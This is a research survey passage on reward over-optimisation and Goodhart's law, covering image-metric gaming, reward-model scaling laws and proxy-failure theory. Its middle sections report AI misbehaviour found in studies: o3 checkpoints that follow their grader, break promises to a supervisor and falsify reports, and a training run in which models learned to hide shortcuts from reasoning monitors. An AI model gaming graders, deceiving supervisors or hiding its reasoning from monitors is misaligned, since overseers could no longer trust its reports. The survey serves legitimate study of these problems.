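Variety rose by 14% to 19%, and the reward did not fall. However, Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the Flow-GRPO runs because it slows the improvement in quality. The results therefore don't establish that the new method beats ordinary Flow-GRPO. The researchers also give no DreamSim value for the untrained models, so readers can't tell how much of the original variety remains.

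The bonus has a weakness similar to the Inception Score's. It depends only on cluster sizes, so a generator that produced one fixed image per cluster would score as well as one that produced endless variety within each cluster. The definition of the bonus also uses DreamSim, so DreamSim's measure of variety is not fully independent of the training.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) calls the underlying problem "preference mode collapse" and describes other remedies. One, DisCo, compares all the faces in a picture and penalises those that look too alike. Another is based on the observation that changes along the path from noise to image affect quality, while changes at right angles to it affect only variety.

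### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had already measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far against a reward model. The experiments needed many measurements of true preference, which would have been expensive to collect from people, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

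They then optimised language models against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as Ma and colleagues later selected images. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

The fitted curves for the gold score, R, use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

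Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the gain from moving away from the starting model, and β describes how quickly that gain wears off. This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

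With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, where the divergence is 6.25. The divergence for n answers is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers would raise the proxy score but lower the true one.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Larger language models gained less from training against the reward models, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence as those of smaller ones.

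In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Flow-GRPO reached the same reward with the penalty as without it, and produced better images with it. This appears to contradict the earlier result, but the two may be compatible. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty allowed a higher proxy score at the same divergence, so a model trained with it can reach a given proxy score while staying closer to its starting point. If the model trained without it has already passed the peak in true score, staying closer means a better true score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warned that their result might depend on the training settings.

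### Later work on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge of true quality, the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the 2022 curve, so the evidence for a rise and fall in quality is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

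Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth moving from the starting model with a given amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they proved that the average gain in true reward cannot exceed:

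σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and carry no information about the rest. The expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution grows only with the square root of log n.

If p is 0.01, then 10,000 comparisons support a useful divergence of about 5.3 and a gain of at most 3.3σ. A million comparisons, a hundred times as many, raise these to 9.9 and 4.5σ, so the maximum gain increases by only 37%.

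Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The bound levels off as K grows, so it indicates when further training stops helping but doesn't predict how far the true reward will fall. Both this study and the 2022 study used a reward model in place of people, so they measure the gap between two networks.

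### Models that follow their grader

A language model can exploit a reward model's errors without internally representing how its developers score it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training also makes a model's behaviour depend on what it has learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call this reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

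Their method separates the two:

1. Take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles.
2. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one option and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and compare how often they choose each option.

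Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests. Setting two parties against each other also matters, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that users or developers wanted the same thing as the grader, so following the grader proved little.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, saved at different stages of a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Some documents concerned neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly when it conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with what a fictional EU law required. When the conflict was between two of these other parties,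 the results changed comparatively little during training.

A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table gives the share of trials in which it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

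| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it trained on the documents, so most of the difference comes from the other copy, which became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

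The researchers first checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. The increase during o3's training was clear in only two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed in the others. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, so the results do not show how the released o3 would behave.

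Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) follows this work with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

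How often released models cheat is changing quickly. Højmark and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR, which detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

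### A penalty on visible shortcuts

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google described what happened when such signs accidentally became part of the training target.

The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. A penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run:

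- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the solutions got worse. If the 26% refers to the increase in shortcuts themselves, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

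A comparison of rewards explains the change. Suppose a shortcut earns S, an honest attempt earns H, and mentioning a shortcut lowers the reward by P. A model that takes the shortcut then earns S − P if it mentions the shortcut and S if it doesn't, so it earns more by staying silent whenever P is positive. An honest attempt earns more than a silent shortcut only if H is greater than S, and the penalty changes neither H nor S.

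Before the penalty, the model had no incentive to hide its shortcuts, and its reasoning mentioned 88.8% of them, so the wording was a useful proxy. The penalty created that incentive, and by the end the reasoning mentioned only 63.6% of shortcuts. This made the absence of suspicious wording weaker evidence of honest work.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. The quoted passage gives no comparison for the shortcuts themselves, so the 26% increase in shortcuts may have come from the rest of the training.

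Developers can also monitor a network's internal activity for signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which such a monitor found these signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Penalising the monitor's signal during training could create the same problem again by favouring shortcuts that the monitor fails to detect.

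## Goodhart's law and theories of proxy failure

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they set targets for the money supply. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down, and the definitions that central banks had chosen as targets seemed to be the worst affected.

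In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls remarking at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it as a means of control. He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the law's first appearance to his conference paper *Problems of Monetary Management*.

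The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used it in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper about the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the wording to Keith Hoskin, whom Strathern cited. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students.

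Goodhart's remark is about the relationship between money and income, so economists could check whether it had collapsed. Strathern's sentence is more categorical and is only about the measure. For the Inception Score, Goodhart's regularity is the link between score and human judgement that Salimans and colleagues reported in 2016. Strathern's example of the degree is closer to today's rankings, where generators are expected to outscore real photographs and nearly all do.

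### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds, which often occur together:

- **Regressional.** A high score comes partly from the goal and partly from error, so selecting high scores also selects errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the goal and an independent error follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1, the expected goal is only 80% of the score, with both measured from their averages.
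- **Extremal.** Extreme scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.
- **Causal.** Someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the relationship. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without any learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better.
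- **Adversarial.** Other people with different goals respond to the proxy. According to a well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional failure is the mildest, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

### Which kind fits the image metrics?

The Kaggle dog competition closely resembles the cobra story because some entrants copied training photographs to win prizes. A prize was enough to make copying common, though Bai and colleagues note that most earlier studies had treated it as an extreme or hypothetical case.

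Diffusion models trained on few images copy them even when no adversary is involved. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats overfitting, where a model learns the accidental details of its training data, as an instance of the law. That makes unintentional copying closer to regressional failure, with the training error as the proxy.

Barratt and Sharma's altered GAN outputs are a causal failure, like the teacher changing grades, because they scored about 900 but looked no more natural. Their images made from random pixels are also an extremal failure, because they are nothing like the photographs the classifier was trained on. Although the alterations are called adversarial noise, neither case is an adversarial failure, because Barratt and Sharma altered the images themselves and no second party with different goals was involved. The same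 images would be an adversarial failure if someone submitted them to win a contest.

The generator that produces one image per class is the hardest case to fit into Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because their definition requires optimisation and Lucic and colleagues described the generator without any search that led to it. The nearest match is extremal failure. The collapsed generators of 2016 had low scores, so score and variety seemed to go together, but a generator can reach the maximum score with only one image per class. Truncation is a real counterpart to this generator, and using it to raise the score is a causal failure.

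### Scores that depend on a summary

A simpler explanation of the stored images needs no optimisation at all. Write T(p) for some summary of what a generator p produces, and suppose the score S depends only on that summary:

S(p) = f(T(p))

If two generators have the same summary, they must have the same score, however different their images are.

| Score | Summary | Outputs with the same summary |
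|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Distribution of label probabilities | Endless lynxes, or one lynx, with identical label probabilities |
| FID | Mean and covariance of the features | Two bell curves centred on −1 and 1 with variance 1, or the points −√2 and √2 |
| KID | Averages of products of up to three features | The same two examples |
| Average reward | Average of the scores of single images | Many images with equal rewards, or one of them repeated |

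A perfect score guarantees only the properties shared by all sets of outputs that achieve it. This explains why a bad generator can score as well as a good one, but it doesn't predict which of them training will produce.

### Strictly proper scores

Statisticians have studied scores that avoid such ties since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed one for weather forecasts. A scoring rule S(p, x) rates a predicted distribution p after the outcome x is known. If higher is better and the true distribution is q, the rule is proper when, for every p:

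E[S(q, x)] ≥ E[S(p, x)], with x drawn from q

*Continuous Visual Autoregressive Generation via Score Maximization* (2025), which uses scoring rules to train an image generator, calls a rule strictly proper if a predicted distribution gets the best expected score only when it equals the true distribution. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that every strictly proper rule defines a divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

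Suppose 50% of real lynx photographs show the animal standing, 30% sitting and 20% lying down. One possible rule picks a photograph at random and gives the generator a score of p(x), the share of its images that have the same pose. The quadratic rule instead gives 2p(x) − Σp², where the sum is over the three poses.

| What the generator draws | Expected p(x) | Expected 2p(x) − Σp² |
|---|---|---|
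| All three poses in their true shares | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Only standing lynxes | 0.50 | 0 |

The first rule rewards a generator for drawing only the most common pose. Under the quadratic rule, a generator scores lower than the true distribution by Σ(p − q)², which is zero only if it draws every pose in the right proportion.

The Inception Score isn't a scoring rule in this sense, because it never uses a real image x. The Fréchet distance does use real images, but distributions other than the true one can also bring it to zero. The Gaussian-kernel MMD corresponds to a strictly proper rule.

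Many generators produce samples but not their probabilities p(x), which rules out the logarithmic score, ln p(x). *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) shows that some other losses remain proper when the evaluator estimates them from samples and corrects for the estimation error. The quadratic rule is easy to estimate because Σp² is the probability that two generated images show the same pose.

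In principle, then, a strictly proper score separates the stored images from the real distribution. In practice, the guarantee weakens in three ways.

A strictly proper score guarantees only that the real distribution has the best expected score, so sampling error can hide a small loss of variety. Suppose a fourth pose makes up 0.1% of real photographs and a generator replaces it with standing lynxes. The quadratic score falls by only 0.000002. With 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, even an efficient estimate of the difference has a standard error of about 0.00003. Counting poses is a cruder check, but it would reveal the loss, because about 50 real images would show the fourth pose and no generated ones would.

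Researchers apply these scores to a network's features, so only the true distribution of features is optimal. Different images with the same features still get the same score, because the features only summarize the images.

If the evaluator uses a fixed set of photographs in place of the true distribution, a generator can do no better than to reproduce that set in the same proportions. Under a strictly proper score, no other output does as well. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* therefore requires test images that do not appear in the training set. It also proposes generating more images than the training set contains and checking whether they match the test images better than the training set does. Copying the training set no longer earns a perfect score when the test images are held out, but it still has an advantage, as Gulrajani and colleagues found with the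 FID.

### When can nobody hack a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied agents that choose actions to earn rewards. A policy, π, is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

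"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

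Even this proxy fails if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 2 to the owner. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom half the time raises the proxy score to 1.5 but lowers the value to the owner to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their theorem assumes a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that can vary slightly in every direction. Under these assumptions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so if two reward functions rank policies differently and neither values them all equally, some small change in policy raises expected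 reward under one and lowers it under the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, although it may not be the one in use. By analogy, the Inception Score could be safe for ranking a few particular generators but unsafe as a training target.

The definition of hackability applies directly to the Inception Score. Replacing the varied generator that scored 2.02 with three stored pictures raises the score to 3 and removes the variety. The theorem applies only by analogy, because neither the score nor variety is linear in how often the generator produces each image. A generator that alternates between two pictures is more varied than one that always produces the same picture, but if variety were linear, it would only be the average of the variety of two such single-picture generators.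 For the same reason, no fixed reward for single images can fully express a preference for variety.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training would almost never produce the harmful change.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a proxy omits part of what people value. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and each attribute has a minimum value.

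Their first theorem states that if optimising the proxy settles at one point, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

To apply this to the Inception Score, suppose a generator has three non-negative attributes: recognisability (a), evenness of labels (b) and within-class variety (v). The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The true value is a + b + v, while the proxy is a + b.

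| Stage | a | b | v | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 9.6 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Highest true value | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The generator with the best proxy score has no variety within a class. Unlimited optimisation therefore leads to one image per class under the theorem, provided that variety competes with the attributes the score measures. Truncation creates that competition, but some recent generators have a higher Inception Score than real photographs with no lower recall, so raising the score does not always require giving up variety.

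The Inception Score leaves out natural appearance as well as variety, so the theorem also fits the generator that Yang and colleagues pushed to a score of 660.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. One condition is that the possible states of the world with utility at or above any given level form a closed and bounded set. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Within-class variety can't fall below one image per class, so the theorem doesn't imply an unlimited loss for the Inception Score unless a complete lack of variety makes the images worthless to the user. In the example, the true value after full optimisation is slightly higher than at the start.

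### How far can one safely optimise an imperfect proxy?

In the same example, optimising the proxy helps until all three attributes reach 5.8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that, if the optimiser wastes nothing, a proxy made of the attributes that currently contribute most to true utility relative to the resources they use will improve that utility near the starting point. The person can then revise the proxy as priorities change. Holding the omitted attributes constant also prevents the harm, although this is difficult when nobody has listed them.

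Some errors do no harm even under strong optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always exceeds the true reward by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so choosing the best of n outputs works as well as with the true reward. But a correct ranking isn't always enough for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that errors can slow learning without changing the ranking, and that a reward model whose scores barely vary provides little training signal.

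*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or follow the familiar pattern of rising and then falling.

Which one occurs depends partly on where the proxy's errors are. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the order of the best outputs with proxies that reverse the order of the worst. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen output when true quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the proxy reverses the order within half of that range.

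| Outputs to choose from | Best half in reverse order | Worst half in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Both proxies rank a quarter of all pairs wrongly, and they perform equally well when choosing between two outputs. When choosing among 100 outputs, one is almost perfect and the other is barely better than random. A metric's average agreement with people therefore doesn't show how much optimisation it can withstand.

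The effect of Goodhart's law also depends on the size of rare errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the proxy as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, the effect is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mainly from error, and among those scores, higher ones go with lower values of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi let the goal and the error depend on each other. When both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the score, even though their correlation among the top scores shrinks to zero. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. In another example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected goal then falls towards zero as the score rises, and it falls faster when very large errors are rarer. Adversarial noise scored 986, which suggests that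 the Inception Score can have very large errors.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend limited optimisation even with a very poor proxy. They consider an agent that maximises:

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P is the agent's distribution over policies, P₀ is a baseline chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward, and λ is the strength of optimisation. The objective is the same as the one used in reward training, with λ = 1/β. Goldilocks' Law states that for any limit on how much information a proxy can carry about the true reward, however small, some proxy within that limit and some value of λ do better than the baseline. The only condition is that some baseline policies are better than others.

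The result doesn't show that every proxy helps, or how to find the right λ. Marklund and colleagues also prove that when outcomes are hard to bring about reliably, a fully optimised proxy needs an enormous amount of information about the true reward to be safe. That proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, or at least of any outside its own group of similar outcomes.

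Deciding when to stop optimizing a proxy requires a standard for harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when the true reward falls below the base policy's. If the FID stands in for the true reward and untruncated BigGAN is the base, mild truncation is not hacking because it improves the FID, but the truncation that gives the highest Inception Score is, since it makes the FID much worse.

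Stopping early enough to be certain of avoiding harm can mean giving up substantial reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule in small simulated environments. The rule prevented the true reward from falling in every case, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.
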